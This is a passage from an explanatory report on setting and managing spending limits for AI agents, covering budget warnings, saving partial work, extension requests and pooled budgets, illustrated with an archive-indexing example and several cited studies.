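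Evidence on warning the agent is mixed. Liu and colleagues' running budget display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine pairings of three models with three sets of search questions. But Ramp Labs' agents ignored a similar counter, and a balance they could check didn't keep the agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' test from failing. None of these studies tested a single warning shortly before the limit, or a warning sent to the budget holder. Warning the budget holder seems the more promising of the two because it doesn't depend on the agent's attention.

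### Saved progress

Stopping an agent costs much less if its finished work is saved. Suppose the archive agent is working from poor scans and is stopped at $500. If its entries were saved, the company can complete the index for another $400 instead of starting over and paying the full $900.

The best evidence for having agents produce usable work before they reach a limit is the software-repair study by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, in which restarted runs failed far less often when they could reuse the earlier run's code changes. *Odysseys* also supports this, since six of the 12 runs in which Opus 4.6 scored zero at 100 steps had kept gathering information and never produced the required document. If the company asked for a rough but usable result first and improvements later, it would have something when the money ran out.

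What the agent saves also matters. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a research system that restarts each agent from its own earlier conversation. If an agent had decided to stop, it mostly repeats that decision, so the extra tokens achieve little. An agent halted by a cap may behave differently, but it still seems safer to save the index entries and a list of unread files, and to give a fresh session those instead of the whole conversation.

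### A request that explains the change

An extension request should state what has changed since the company set the limit. In *When your agent needs to spend more than you told it to*, Kynes describes a research job with a $100 budget that grows from 5 markets to 40, raising the true cost to $800. She wants the agent to pause and ask, then receive the reply without restarting the task. The reply might set a new budget and name two markets to skip. Kynes builds agent infrastructure and offers no data, but the example shows why a yes-or-no button can be too limited, since the approver may prefer a smaller job to a larger bill.

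For the archive, the request could show that the agent has indexed 4,000 of 10,000 files for $312, that most of a random sample are poor scans, and that the whole job will cost about $900 including the register. It could also include the option of indexing only the last five years. Software outside the agent should supply the file count and the spending, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report.

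None of the experiments described so far tests whether such an explanation improves decisions about extensions. The closest evidence is from Hossain and colleagues. Their more detailed screens reduced approvals of good requests as well as bad ones, so a fuller request might not reduce false stops.

### Pooling what is left over

When jobs share a budget, money left over from cheap ones can pay for expensive ones. Suppose the company has $6,000 to index ten archives. As before, half need $300, 30 per cent need $500 and 20 per cent need $900. A limit of $600 per job stops all the $900 jobs, which are the archives of poor scans, or two in ten on average. If all ten jobs share the $6,000, the money covers every job about 96 per cent of the time, assuming that there are no runaways and that the archives' conditions are independent of one another.

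*Agent Contracts* doesn't test whether its shared pool lets more jobs finish. *R³-Bench* suggests that the company shouldn't leave the division to the agent. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the model would have solved more problems with the best possible split of the same budget than with its own. No real budget holder could know that split in advance. But with moderate budgets and no tools, even an equal split beat the model's own for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its results section.

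Models without tools also tended to spend according to the order of the problems, and their accuracy was lower on the last problem than on the first. With a shared archive budget, the first few jobs could similarly use money that later ones need. The holder can limit this by keeping a $900 cap on each job and releasing leftover money only when a job finishes. A runaway job could then take at most $900 of the $6,000 pool.
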